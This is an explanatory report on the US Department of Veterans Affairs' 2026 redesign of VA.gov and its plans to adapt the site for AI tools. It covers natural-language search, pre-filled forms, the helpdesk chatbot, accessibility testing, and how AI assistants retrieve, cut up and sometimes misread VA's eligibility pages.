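# How US Veterans Affairs plans to adapt VA.gov for AI tools

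## What VA announced in November 2026, and the background

On November 13, 2026, Zack Schwartz of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) described a new homepage for VA.gov, the department's main public website, and said that changes to suit AI tools would follow. He was speaking at the VA Modernization Forum, a conference hosted by the trade publisher GovCIO Media & Research. Schwartz is principal deputy assistant secretary in VA's Office of Information and Technology (OIT), which runs the department's computer systems, including VA.gov. VA provides health care, benefits and burials to veterans and their families.

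The homepage had gone live that same week, around Veterans Day. Will (2026), in *VA website gets a redesign with more AI-friendly updates coming*, reported Schwartz's remarks for the news site FedScoop, some of them from the stage and some from conversation with him. He credited the simpler design to tens of thousands of veteran surveys and listed its new features, such as search in everyday language and pre-filled forms. All of that existed by the time he spoke. Most of the AI work did not. Sorted by how far each item had got, his statements were these:

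| Subject | What Schwartz said | Status on November 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homepage | VA has launched a simpler site that draws on veteran surveys | Done |
| Veterans' use of AI | VA has logs showing that veterans use AI to interact with the department | Done, in that VA holds the logs; Will reports no figures |
| How AI moves around the site | OIT is learning how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, navigate VA.gov | Under way |
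| America.gov | VA has been working with America.gov, the federal government's AI chatbot | Under way |
| Skills | OIT will "build skills", meaning reusable instructions for AI tools, from what it learns | Planned, no date |
| Next releases | More releases will come around January | Planned for about January 2027 |
| Updates for LLMs | OIT is aiming for more website updates related to LLMs next year | Planned for 2027 |
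| Cost | The financial costs of AI "are still unknown" | Open |

The claim about the logs is the most important, because it is the reason for the rest, and the hardest to assess. A website's log ordinarily records which page a program requested, when, and the name the program supplied. VA could recognize a visit by an AI company's software from such a record, but the record alone would not show whether a veteran, a relative, a paid claims consultant or nobody in particular had prompted the visit. Schwartz may also have meant a different kind of log. VA runs its own chatbots, including an AI helpdesk chatbot that Will (2026) covered in August in *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year*. Transcripts of those conversations would be direct evidence that veterans use VA's AI, but not that they use outside products. The remarks that Will quotes are consistent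 with either kind of log.

Schwartz promised more releases around January, but nothing in Will's account ties them to AI. The updates for LLMs are due "next year", which could mean early or late in the year. *VA plans further VA.gov updates as it looks to expand AI integration* (Dille, 2026) also separates the January releases from the LLM updates. Will reports only that VA has been working with America.gov, while Dille says the purpose is to shape how AI tools interact with VA's website.

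Schwartz's remark about cost is even vaguer, and he had no budget figure. Will reports the remark alongside the work with America.gov, so Schwartz may have meant VA's share of that platform's cost or the cost of running AI tools in general.

He also discussed security, including a "security wrapper" that VA has developed with cybersecurity companies, which he compared to the protections of commercial banks. He wanted more AI in security work too, such as patching. Using AI to defend VA's systems is separate from letting AI tools visit VA.gov on someone's behalf.

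Schwartz's statements may be accurate, but they are an official's account of his own program, and VA has published few technical details to check them against. He made them at a trade conference, where officials go to announce progress and seldom face hard questions. Contractors also have an interest in the story. GovCIO (2026), a technology company that shares its name with the forum's host, issued a press release on November 30 about the "high-impact results" of its own work with VA on modernizing VA.gov. Elsewhere that week, in Federal News Network's *VA introduces new technology tools for veterans coming online this month* (2026), Schwartz made the general case for the new tools, saying that they make it easier to engage with VA and help ensure that veterans and families receive the benefits they have earned.

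Schwartz took up his post earlier in 2026, and as a deputy he may not make the final decisions on OIT's priorities. President Donald Trump nominated Gary Shatswell to lead VA's technology operations. Shatswell told lawmakers in June that, if confirmed, one of his first tasks would be to create a program management office (Graham, 2026, *VA CIO nominee vows to create program management office*). Schwartz told Will that the process was incremental and that the time for "science experiments" was over. He also hopes other agencies will follow VA's example, and planned to meet Carter Farmer, the incoming federal chief information officer, to discuss its AI work.

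### Models, assistants and agents

Schwartz used the term "LLMs" when he described what his office is studying. An LLM, or large language model, is a generative AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (Harris, 2025), testimony to Congress on VA's use of AI, describes generative systems as ones that create outputs using algorithms, which often learn from text.

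People usually use an LLM through an AI assistant, a product that runs on the LLM and answers their questions, often after looking up web pages. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a familiar example. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be a resource for veterans who are navigating their benefits, changing careers or moving into civilian life, as Graham (2026) reported on November 30 in *OpenAI seeks to grow ChatGPT use among veterans*. VA does not run ChatGPT, but it controls the text on VA.gov that ChatGPT and other assistants may look up.

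An AI agent is an LLM-based system that takes actions as well as answering. It can open pages, follow links and fill in forms.

Suppose a veteran with hearing loss wants to know about disability compensation, the monthly payment for conditions that stem from military service. An assistant might read VA's eligibility page and summarize it. An agent might go on to open the claim form and start filling it in. Both need text they can find and read correctly. The agent also needs buttons and form fields that software can operate and, at some point, permission to act for the veteran.

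It is not clear which of these VA has in mind. Schwartz said OIT was watching how LLMs "navigate" the site and how they were "maneuvering", which sounds more like agents than assistants, and a skill in the technical sense is something given to an agent. But people, including officials, use all of these words loosely, and an assistant that fetches one page after another to find an answer could also be said to navigate.

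### "Super intelligence" in federal usage

Schwartz complained of security tools that "don't leverage enough SI" and spoke of VA's work "in the SI space". SI stands for super intelligence, which in federal usage just means AI.

The official use of "Super Intelligence" for AI dates from September 29, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), executive agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording unless amended.

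The order changes the name but not the scope. It defines SI using the existing federal definition of artificial intelligence (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)), which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter.

Outside government, AI developers typically use "superintelligence", usually written as one word, to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A reader who took Schwartz's remarks in that sense would misunderstand what veterans are using. The White House changed the name because it holds that the old one implies tools that merely copy human thinking, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies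 to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to consider. That deadline passed on November 28. Both names are in use, so veterans and the people who help them will see both, often for the same software. Giella found a State Department page that calls a program the department's flagship effort on super intelligence and then uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence."

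### VA.gov before the redesign

Changes to VA.gov attract attention because VA is so large. On its promotional page *Veterans First*, VA reports 82.7 million direct care appointments in fiscal year 2026 and more than 300,000 new health care enrollments in 2026 as of October. On the VA.gov homepage, VA invites veterans, service members and family members to apply for health care, file disability claims and use education benefits such as the GI Bill, which helps pay for college and training. With an account, they can manage much of this online.

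For years these tasks were spread across several sites. Veterans could use eBenefits for claims and benefit records, and My HealtheVet for prescriptions and messages to their doctors. The US Digital Service, a team of technologists the White House had recruited to repair government websites, built a third site, Vets.gov, intended as a simpler, plain-language way in. Nextgov reported in *After Listening to Veterans, VA Put All Its Services on One Website* (2018) that the team came to see a separate site as a needless extra step and moved its material into a relaunched VA.gov in November 2018.

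The relaunch also changed how VA arranged its information. The U.S. Digital Service's *Simplifying Veteran‑facing services through VA.gov* describes the earlier website as focused more on the agency's structure than on what veterans needed, so people had to work out which part of VA handled their problem before they could begin. The new version put the most common tasks first, and more than 5,000 veterans, service members, caregivers and relatives contributed to it. VA also promoted a single place for updating contact details, which had previously required visiting several websites or making several phone calls. eBenefits and My HealtheVet kept running alongside the new site, and VA has moved their functions to it in stages.

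The U.S. Digital Service reports that over 10 million people a month tried to use VA's digital tools and content during that period. The average customer satisfaction score on the modernized pages rose from 53 to over 69. After the relaunch, VA.gov handled nearly 1.7 million logins a month, and veterans checked the status of their claims 1.6 million times. These figures are too old to show much about traffic in 2026. The satisfaction score comes from the team that did the work and covers only the pages it had improved.

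VA.gov had far fewer logins each month than visitors. The two counts measure different things, so one shouldn't be divided by the other, but the gap suggests that many visitors read pages without signing in. This matters for the AI plan because outside AI tools can also reach those public pages without a password.

VA asked its users for input on the 2026 redesign, much as it did in 2018 but on a larger scale. Will reports that VA attributes the new homepage to nearly 90,000 survey responses and to testing with veterans. These surveys are good at finding what annoys people who visit the site, but they are likely to miss a veteran who asks ChatGPT a question, gets an answer drawn from a VA page, and never visits. OIT therefore has reason to study its logs as well.

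When VA.gov relaunched in 2018, Robert Wilkie, then the secretary of veterans affairs, called it his department's "new online front door". Under Trump's Executive Order 14432, America.gov is to be "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government", as quoted in Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). A veteran who starts there, or in ChatGPT, could end up relying on VA.gov's pages without seeing the homepage that VA had just rebuilt.

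## The redesigned VA.gov: search, forms and chatbot

Many veterans still go to VA.gov themselves. In the 12 months to November 2026, people signed in about 24 million times and completed almost 70 million tasks, according to VA's *VA.gov performance dashboard*. The November update introduced search in everyday language, pre-filled forms and some changes to sign-in. An AI chatbot had already appeared on the site in August.

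### Search in everyday language

VA's *VA.gov Home* (2026) had a search box, some other search tools and a list of top pages on November 10, when it was probably still in the old design. After the 2018 relaunch, the homepage already linked directly to the 20 most popular services, which accounted for about 80% of the agency's web traffic, according to Nextgov's *Online Health Applications Increased 50 Percent After VA.gov Relaunch* (2019). Search matters more to people with less common needs, especially those who don't know what VA calls the thing they want.

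A former aircraft mechanic might type "my ears won't stop ringing since the Navy, can I get paid for it?" Her query doesn't include "tinnitus," the medical name for her condition, or "disability compensation," the name of the payment.

A keyword search relies on an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists the pages where each word occurs. The software looks up the words in the query, discounts very common ones such as "my" and "for", and ranks pages by how often the rarer words appear. That leaves roughly "ears", "ringing", "Navy" and "paid". A page about Navy service records might well rank above the page about tinnitus. VA could patch this with a list of synonyms linking "ringing" to "tinnitus", but someone has to think of each phrase in advance.

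Search by meaning starts with a model that has learned from large amounts of text. The model turns each page into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. It then does the same to the query, and the software returns the pages whose lists are closest. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows:

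similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the query's list and d is the page's. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the query is (0.6, 0.8), the tinnitus page is (0.8, 0.6) and the Navy records page is (0.96, −0.28). Each arrow has length 1, so the tinnitus page scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the records page scores about 0.58 − 0.22 = 0.35. The tinnitus page ranks first even if it shares hardly any words with the query.

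Search by meaning is weakest at matching exact labels. VA Form 20-0995 is for a supplemental claim, in which a veteran adds new evidence after a decision, and VA Form 20-0996 is for a higher-level review, in which a more senior reviewer looks at the same evidence again. The form numbers differ by one digit and the subjects are nearly the same, so their embeddings are likely to be close, but a keyword search would tell them apart. Search by meaning also returns the nearest page even when no page answers the question, while a keyword search can return no results. Many sites therefore run both methods and merge the results.

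VA does not appear to have disclosed which method or model the search uses. Will describes the feature only as "natural language searching", which could mean an embedding search, a keyword search with an LLM rewriting the query, or a mixture. VA's *VA forms* page (2025) has a separate search where people can look up forms by keyword, form name or form number, which is sensible for anyone with a letter that names a form.

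It is also unclear whether the veteran gets a list of links or a written answer. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs was more open about its own trial. According to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*, the Australian tool uses an OpenAI LLM to write plain-English summaries of publicly available content. The difference matters because a bad summary can read as well as a good one, while people can usually spot a bad link within seconds of opening it.

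These methods can only find what is on the site. By 2019, the relaunch team had rebuilt 200 pages and planned to rewrite, redesign or merge some 200,000 more across VA's many websites, Nextgov reported. If VA keeps an old page about a benefit online alongside the current one, both will be close in meaning to the same question, and the search software will have no basis for ranking the current page higher unless someone marks it as current.

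### Pre-filled forms

VA has published little about how its pre-filled forms work, but most websites pre-fill forms in much the same way. When a person signs in and opens a form, the site uses the account to find their records and copies what it can into the fields, such as name, date of birth, address, phone number and perhaps dates of military service. The person checks these details, corrects any errors, answers the remaining questions and submits the form. Someone who hasn't signed in gets a blank form because the site can't safely identify their records.

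Some VA.gov applications already filled in a few details for signed-in users before the redesign, so the November change probably extends this to more forms or fields. VA hasn't listed which ones.

The contact details probably come from the veteran's VA.gov profile. Since July 2018, changing them there has updated them across VA systems, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *A personalized homepage for Veterans on VA.gov*. VA advertised the feature to veterans in an email, *One time, One place*, which covered name and address changes. On its forms page, VA lists disability compensation, claims and appeals, and health care among the services that use the profile's contact details.

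Sharing records like this spreads mistakes as easily as corrections. Say the mechanic moved in the spring and never updated her profile. When she opens a disability claim in November, the form shows her old address. People tend to skim details that are already filled in, and she misses it. VA then mails a notice about a medical exam to her old apartment, and it may deny the claim if she doesn't attend. Filling in a blank field would have taken her 20 seconds and made her think about where she lives.

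This can't be rare. In November 2026 alone, VA counted 56,685 completed updates to contact information and preferences, and 43,521 to direct deposit details. After each change of address, the record is out of date until it is updated, sometimes for a long time.

If a veteran corrects her address on a claim form, VA might save the new address to her profile or use it only for that claim, depending on how it built the form. If VA uses it only for the claim, her prescriptions could keep going to the old address while her claim letters reach the new one. A wrong discharge date is harder to fix and may need a correction outside VA, because military service records come from the Department of Defense. VA's forms page sends veterans to that department's milConnect website to request those records.

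Pre-filling can also save only so much time, because a new claim mostly requires information VA doesn't already have, such as what happened, when the symptoms began and which doctors have treated them. Cutting questions would help more with those parts. *VA's push to shorten benefits forms needs more public input* (Graham, 2026) reported that in July VA asked veterans and others to comment on changes to two lengthy applications.

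The largest claim about time saved comes from Jessie Posilkin, acting director of the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies' technology projects. She said the fund's investment in using AI to digitize and centralize VA forms would save veterans more than 2,000 years, or over 17 million hours, Will reported in August. This is a forecast, and Posilkin was asking Congress to reauthorize her fund at the time. Will gives no baseline or period for it. The figure shouldn't be credited to the November redesign, because digitizing paper forms and pre-filling online ones are separate improvements.

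### What the survey evidence shows

VA titled its Veterans Day press release *New on VA.gov: time-saving upgrades shaped by Veterans*, claiming both that veterans shaped the upgrades and that the upgrades save time. Its evidence, nearly 90,000 survey responses plus testing with veterans, mostly concerns veterans' role in shaping the upgrades.

VA can use complaints about the old site to decide where to spend its money. But VA presents the responses as the reason for the redesign, so most must have come in before the public had used the new homepage, and they can't show whether it is better than the old one.

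If VA had picked the survey's 90,000 users at random, the margin of error on any percentage would be about a third of a percentage point. But website surveys usually reach people who are already on the site and choose to answer. They tend to miss people who gave up, phoned instead or find the survey itself hard to use. Collecting more responses the same way doesn't reduce that bias.

Usability testing can answer the question more directly. In an ordinary test, a researcher gives someone a task, such as finding the form for a higher-level review, and watches where they get stuck. Testing even a small group will reveal serious problems. Will doesn't say how many veterans took part in VA's testing or what tasks they attempted, so it is hard to tell how much the testing shows.

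To show that tasks have become easier, VA would need to compare the old and new versions on the share of people who finish a task, the time they take, the mistakes they make and the number who end up phoning. The most reliable comparison would randomly assign half of visitors to each version for a few weeks. VA doesn't seem to have published any such comparison.

The evidence for the 2018 relaunch was somewhat better because it was a count of what people did rather than an opinion score. Nextgov reported at the time that online applications for health care rose by 50% after the relaunch. But publicity or a rise in demand could account for part of the increase, and more applications do not mean that each one took less time.

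VA does publish monthly figures on its dashboard. For the purposes of the survey behind them, a satisfied user is one who gives a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. These are some of the results for November 2026:

| Task | Times completed | Ratings received | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the status of a claim or appeal | 515,746 | 1,421 | 61.6% |
| Download benefits letters | 135,916 | 133 | 72.2% |
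| Update contact information and preferences | 56,685 | 18 | 66.7% |
| Schedule and view appointments | 52,546 | 469 | 73.1% |
| File for disability compensation | 44,658 | 338 | 89.6% |
| Update direct deposit information | 43,521 | 5 | 40.0% |

Very few people leave a rating. The 66.7% for contact information comes from 18 users, 12 of whom were satisfied. Even if those 18 were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 84%. The figure for direct deposit is almost useless because it comes from only five people.

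The claim-status score is based on many ratings but is hard to interpret. Only about six in ten users who rated checking a claim's status were satisfied, compared with nearly nine in ten who rated filing a disability claim, even though filing is long and tedious and checking a status takes a moment. Some of the dissatisfied users may have been reacting to their claim still being pending rather than to the web page, and a new homepage won't change that. The November figures also include days before and after the redesign, so December will be the first full month that could show an effect.

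### The helpdesk chatbot

By September 2022, VA's *Contact us* page offered an earlier chatbot for questions about benefits and services, with a warning that it wouldn't connect anyone to a person. According to an undated article on VirginiaNavigator, a site that lists services in Virginia, more than 36,000 people had asked that chatbot at least one question. They spent about three minutes with it on average, mostly on education, claims, eligibility for benefits and health care.

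In August 2026 VA launched a new version of its chatbot that runs on an LLM. It was released in beta, open to the public but still being tested. Older chatbots typically match a question to one of a set of prepared answers, whereas an LLM composes a new reply each time. This helps it handle unexpected wording and follow-up questions, but also makes its replies harder to check in advance. According to Will, Luciana Morais, a product owner at VA, said the team had to write its own AI governance documents before the launch.

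The chatbot answers common questions about benefits and services and directs people to the right part of the site. VA press secretary Quinn Slaven said it is meant to improve navigation and help veterans find relevant information. VA tells people not to use it for emergencies or medical matters, discourages them from entering personal information, and warns that its answers may be inaccurate.

VA hasn't publicly said which model runs the chatbot or the new search, and there are several candidates. In June FedScoop reported that VA had licenses for government or enterprise versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and could also use LLMs through its Amazon and Microsoft cloud services.

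Because users don't sign in, the chatbot can't look up their information. It can't tell a veteran whether her claim is pending, though it might explain what "pending" usually means. Checking on a claim or appeal is by far the most common completed task that VA lists separately on its dashboard, so the chatbot can't help with what signed-in users most often come to do.

At launch, the chatbot also couldn't hand a conversation to a person, so a veteran who got stuck had to start again through another channel. A proper handoff would pass the conversation along so that the veteran didn't have to explain everything twice. The channels on a more recent VA *Contact us* page include a general phone line that is open around the clock, a benefits hotline that is open from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, and Ask VA, an online form that takes 2 to 15 minutes to fill in and should bring a reply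 within seven business days. VA also puts a link to the Veterans Crisis Line at the top of its pages, separate from the chatbot.

VA promised that later in 2026 the chatbot would offer personalized help to people who sign in, provide support from live agents, and appear on more VA pages. None of these changes appears to have arrived by early December. Will's November article doesn't include them in its list of new features, and VA doesn't seem to have announced them elsewhere. The "single sign-on" in that article concerns how people get into the site, not whether a chatbot can use their records. VA could still meet its timetable, but it has less than four weeks left.

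Signing in will also complicate what VA tells users about privacy. According to Will, the chatbot would not collect identifying information at launch, and VA would not pool users' information to find ways to improve the tool. A chatbot that discusses someone's claim has to handle identifying information, so VA will have to reword at least the first promise. The second is already a little puzzling, because Morais wrote that her team would be "continuously monitoring, learning, and improving". The team may learn from test questions that its own staff write, or VA's terms may be looser than Will's summary. VA would do well to clarify this before it asks veterans to sign in.

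### Accessibility and the dispute over automated testing

Many of the people VA serves have disabilities, often the ones they are claiming compensation for. A blind veteran may use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. Others magnify the text, or navigate with a keyboard because they can't use a mouse. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their websites usable by people with disabilities.

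The new features can create new barriers. A screen reader may not announce a chatbot's reply unless the page's code marks that area as one to announce. A pre-filled form is quicker for someone who types with difficulty, but easier to get wrong for someone who has to listen to each field in turn and is tempted to skip ahead. VA has said that it wants the chatbot to be accessible to every veteran, including those who use assistive technologies. VA's *Try the new medical records tool on VA.gov* describes similar improvements elsewhere, with reports that people can read in a browser without downloading a document and changes for those who use screen readers. VA gives no test results with these descriptions.

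VA also depends in part on the U.S. Web Design System (USWDS), a set of shared designs, code and guidance that helps agencies keep their websites consistent and accessible. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides common services to other agencies, has run USWDS for about a decade. VA's own design system for VA.gov builds on it. The banner at the top of VA.gov that explains how to recognize an official government site is a standard USWDS component.

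In September 2026 a new team took over the U.S. Web Design System (USWDS). Ryan Parker, a self-described AI engineer from the Treasury Department, replaced Anne Petersen as its lead and then posted plans to "automate as much accessibility testing as possible" in current and future versions. Accessibility experts and contributors to the project objected, FedScoop reported in *A Trump team wants to automate U.S. Web Design System accessibility testing* (2026).

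Parker said that the new team wanted to build on the existing work and maintain the standards that make the system valuable. In the posts FedScoop quotes, he mostly states aims rather than arguing for them, but there is a reasonable case for automation. A program can check every component each time someone changes the code, which people can't do, and it will catch certain mistakes every time. USWDS had also lost nearly all of its staff and contractor support during the Trump administration, so without automation the remaining people might have been able to do very little testing.

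The critics don't object to automation itself. Matt Henry, the system's former engineering lead, said that USWDS already automated part of its testing, but that only about 30% of the work can be automated reliably. Most of the rest involves judging how well a real person could use the page, particularly with a screen reader or other assistive technology. Sheri Byrne-Haber, who founded the accessibility program at the software company VMware, said that AI working alone detects only about half of violations. The two figures don't conflict, because Henry was estimating a share of the testing work and Byrne-Haber a share of the violations. Both are rough estimates from experienced people who strongly dislike the new team's approach.

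The remaining work is hard to automate. For example, a program can confirm that an address field on a VA form has a label and enough contrast between its text and background. It is much less able to judge whether a blind veteran who hears the label and then her old address would realize she can change it. The best way to find out is to watch blind veterans use the form.

The critics were also angry about how the takeover happened. According to FedScoop, the new team removed contributors from the project's public code repository, deleted posts and blocked people from commenting. One contributor asked which agencies and other stakeholders had helped set the priorities. Another worried that recent changes looked "vibe coded", meaning someone had relied on AI to write code without fully understanding it. Outside volunteers had been finding and fixing problems while the project was short of staff.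 Losing them would leave more accessibility problems for the team's automated tests to catch.

The critics have the stronger case on the main question, at least against any plan that replaces people. Whether Parker's plan does is unclear from his wording, because "as much as possible" could mean the 30% that Henry accepts or much more.

None of this shows that VA.gov has become less accessible. VA can test a new version of USWDS, including with disabled veterans, before adopting it. But a fault in a shared component could still reach VA.gov through a routine update while VA is also changing its search, forms and chatbot.

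## How AI tools find and read VA.gov pages

When a veteran asks an outside assistant a question instead of using VA's new search box, the answer depends on how much of VA's text the assistant's software found and copied. Suppose a former Army truck driver worked in Iraq in 2005 beside burn pits, where the military burned its waste in the open air. He left active duty in 2006 and never signed up for VA health care. In December 2026, he asks an assistant whether he can enroll now.

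He very probably can. VA explains the rules on a public page, *The PACT Act and your VA benefits*. The PACT Act is a 2022 law that expanded care and benefits for veterans exposed to burn pits, Agent Orange and other toxic substances.

### From the question to the answer

AI companies publish only some details of how their assistants read the web, but most assistants go through roughly the same steps.

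The LLM first decides whether to search. If it answers from its training data, it doesn't visit VA.gov, and the answer may be as old as that data. If it searches, it turns the driver's question into one or more short queries, such as "PACT Act burn pits enroll VA health care".

The queries go to a search index. A company builds one with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and saves their text. America.gov's chatbot uses an index of federal sites. Some assistants work from the saved copy of a VA page, which may be a day or several months old. Others fetch the live page, which takes longer but picks up any changes VA has made since the crawler's last visit.

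An AI tool receives a page as HTML, the code a browser uses to draw it, and much of that code has nothing to do with the page's subject. For example, the page with Dille's article about VA's plans also contains menus, privacy notices and headlines of unrelated stories, including one about airport workers' security badges that appears three times. Extraction software tries to remove this material and keep the main text. It relies on rules of thumb, such as that long paragraphs are probably content and lists of links are probably menus. Many of VA's eligibility rules are lists, and some of its most useful lines are links, so the software can easily discard them.

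The software cuts what remains into passages, often of a few hundred words. It scores each passage against the question by matching words, comparing embeddings or both, and gives the best few to the LLM, which writes the reply. Engineers use the term "retrieval" for finding text and supplying it to an LLM. A current LLM could easily take in the whole PACT Act page, so companies that cut it up do so to save time and money.

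### What a cut passage leaves out

The part of the page that answers the driver's question is about 150 words long. The rule in it has this structure:

can enroll now = B and (C1 or C2 or C3)

B means meeting the basic service and discharge requirements. C1 means having served in the Vietnam War, the Gulf War, Iraq, Afghanistan or another combat zone after 9/11. C2 means having deployed in support of the Global War on Terror, and C3 means having been exposure to toxins or other hazards during military service, at home or abroad. The driver meets C1 because he was in Iraq, so his answer doesn't depend on the burn pits.

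The words "burn pits" appear only after the list, in a sentence that gives examples of the hazards in C3. A tool that looked for the closest match to his question might return that sentence and the bullet just above it but leave out B, and the LLM could reasonably conclude that exposure is enough. VA explains on its page *Eligibility for VA health care* that people who enlisted after September 7, 1980 must generally have served 24 continuous months or the full period of their call-up, and that a dishonorable discharge can rule them out. Exceptions include a discharge for a disability that service caused. The assistant would confidently tell a veteran who left after ten months and fits none of the exceptions that he is eligible, but VA would quite possibly turn him down.

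The passage can also lose VA's closing note that people who match none of the descriptions may still be eligible based on their service. C1 to C3 are enough when combined with B, but they aren't the only way to qualify. Without the note, an assistant could tell someone that they don't qualify when they do. That mistake is harder to discover, because a person who believes it may never apply.

Even a complete passage from one page is sometimes not enough to answer a question. For example, VA's pages differ on the eligibility of a National Guard member who breathed in toxic smoke during training and had no other active-duty service. On the PACT Act page, VA says that people exposed during training may be eligible. On the general eligibility page, it rules out anyone whose active-duty status was for training only. It takes a position between these on a local facility's page, *2024 PACT Act health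 care eligibility*, where it says such members may not be able to establish veteran status if the training didn't leave them with a qualifying disability. An AI assistant's answer could depend on which of these pages ranked first.

VA's safest advice is in *Getting started with VA* (2026), which tells veterans that they need to apply to find out whether they are eligible. A good answer to the driver would be that he can probably enroll now if he served his full term and didn't receive a dishonorable discharge. It would add that he doesn't have to file a disability claim first, but that he has to apply to find out for certain.

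### Answers without their questions

Text can go missing before software splits a page into passages. In text copies of VA's PACT Act page, including a fuller one that keeps more of the links, several answers start with "Yes" but have no question before them.

The likely cause is the accordion, a panel that shows a heading and opens when someone clicks on it. In *va-accordion-uswds.stories.jsx*, a demonstration file in VA's published accordion code, most of the headings are written as settings inside a tag, while the paragraphs below them are ordinary text. Software that strips out the tags would therefore lose each question and keep its answer. The file uses the Bill of Rights as sample text, so it doesn't prove that VA built the PACT Act page this way, but it is consistent with the missing questions.

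When text extraction drops a question from a page, the answer that follows can seem to reverse the advice before it. VA encourages veterans to file a Supplemental Claim if it denied their claim for a condition that it now presumes was caused by service. The next answer begins "You don't need to do anything," but it seems to be for people who were still waiting for a decision when VA added their condition to its list of presumptive conditions. Without the question separating the two, an assistant could tell a veteran with a denied claim to do nothing.

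The page also has two similar lists of countries and dates. VA uses one to decide whether to presume a veteran was exposed to burn pits, which matters for disability compensation, and the other for enrollment in health care. Both lists include Iraq from August 2, 1990. Without headings, they are hard to tell apart.

Another site has kept at least one question. VirginiaNavigator's *The PACT Act and Your VA Benefits*, an abridged version from 2024, includes a question about survivors' compensation before the "Yes" that answers it. The question misspells "payments", which suggests that a person typed it from the screen.

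### Deadlines without a year

One of VA's old press releases is an even better example of the driver than the PACT Act page. In *Next PACT Act deadline Sept. 30* (2023), VA gave some veterans until 11:59 p.m. on "Sept. 30" to enroll in VA health care without first applying for benefits. The deadline applied to veterans who had deployed to a combat zone, had never enrolled, and had left active duty between September 11, 2001 and October 1, 2013.

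That sentence doesn't include the year, which appears only in the date line above it, September 5, 2023. If the software separates the two, an assistant might tell the driver in December 2026 that he missed the deadline by two months, or that he has until next September. Both answers would be wrong, because VA started a broader expansion of enrollment on March 5, 2024, and the current page lists no closing date.

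Two days after that release, VA's Boston health system issued a nearly identical one, *Next PACT Act Deadline* (2023), with "Sept. 30, 2023" in the opening sentence. That sentence stays clear wherever the software splits the page. But further down, the release quotes the VA secretary giving the deadline as September 30 with no year, and that passage could mislead if read on its own.

Adding the year doesn't help if the assistant finds only the old text. *Q&A on the new PACT Act and how to access VA benefits*, on the local news site Manchester Ink Link, reprints VA's earlier wording, which gives a special enrollment period from October 1, 2022 to October 1, 2023. An assistant that relied on it would tell the driver that his chance to enroll ended three years ago. VA has since updated its own page, but it can't edit the news site's copy.

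VA's own pages have also been out of date. A May 2024 copy of the eligibility page still listed the helpline's hours for Friday, September 29, and Saturday, September 30. September 29 fell on a Friday in 2023, so the notice was probably left over from the rush before the deadline.

### Pages that are blank to some software

A copy of VA's homepage stored on November 10, 2026, has four empty bullet points under "Other search tools" and nine under "Top pages". Further down, the descriptions of VA's benefits are intact, but the titles that should link to each section are missing. A November 11 copy of *My VA*, the page where people see their own information after signing in, contains only the standard government banner, a mention of the Veterans Crisis Line, and the message "Please wait while we load the application for you."

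VA's server sends HTML with placeholders in it, along with scripts, small programs that the browser runs to fill in the missing links, headings and personal data. This usually takes a second or two, so people rarely notice the placeholders. An AI tool that operates a full browser, even one without a screen, can run the scripts and get the finished page, but a tool that only downloads the HTML gets the placeholders. Running a browser takes more time and computing power, so a company that copies billions of pages has a reason to skip it. Tools differ in whether they run scripts, and a company can change what its tool does without telling anyone.

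Without signing in, an assistant couldn't see anyone's claims on the My VA page even if it ran the page's scripts, but an agent that fills in forms for a signed-in veteran would need the scripts to run. The homepage is a bigger concern because a crawler that doesn't run scripts finds no links in the "Top pages" list, which VA put there to send people to what they most often need. The crawler could still reach those pages through links elsewhere or through a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages. The main text of the PACT Act page came through without trouble, so missing links and headings may be a more common problem on VA.gov than blank pages.

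The homepage copy almost certainly predates the redesign, the other copy may too, and VA may have fixed the lists since. Anyone can roughly check this by opening the new homepage in a browser with scripts turned off.

### What VA can learn from its logs

Will reported Schwartz as saying that the department has "the logs to show" that veterans use AI to interact with VA. If he meant the website's server logs, what VA can prove with them depends on the kind of AI software that visited. A log entry normally includes the page requested, the time, the name the software gives for itself, and the internet address of the computer that made the request.

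| AI visitor | What VA could see | What VA could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler gathering text for training or a search index | A declared name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and requests for many pages | Whether anyone ever asks a question about those pages |
| Assistant fetching a page live for a user | A different declared name, such as ChatGPT-User, and usually one page or a few | Who asked, what they asked and what answer they got |
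| Agent working through a browser | Often the name of an ordinary browser, such as Chrome | That it is an agent, unless its speed or pattern of clicks is unusual |
| Assistant using a stored copy | Nothing when the question comes in | That anyone asked at all |

Live fetches would be the best evidence for Schwartz's claim. If they rose steadily on the PACT Act page, VA could be fairly confident that people were asking assistants about burn pits, but it wouldn't know how many of those people were veterans. On signed-in pages, VA knows whose account is in use, but it would have to work out whether a person or an agent was using it.

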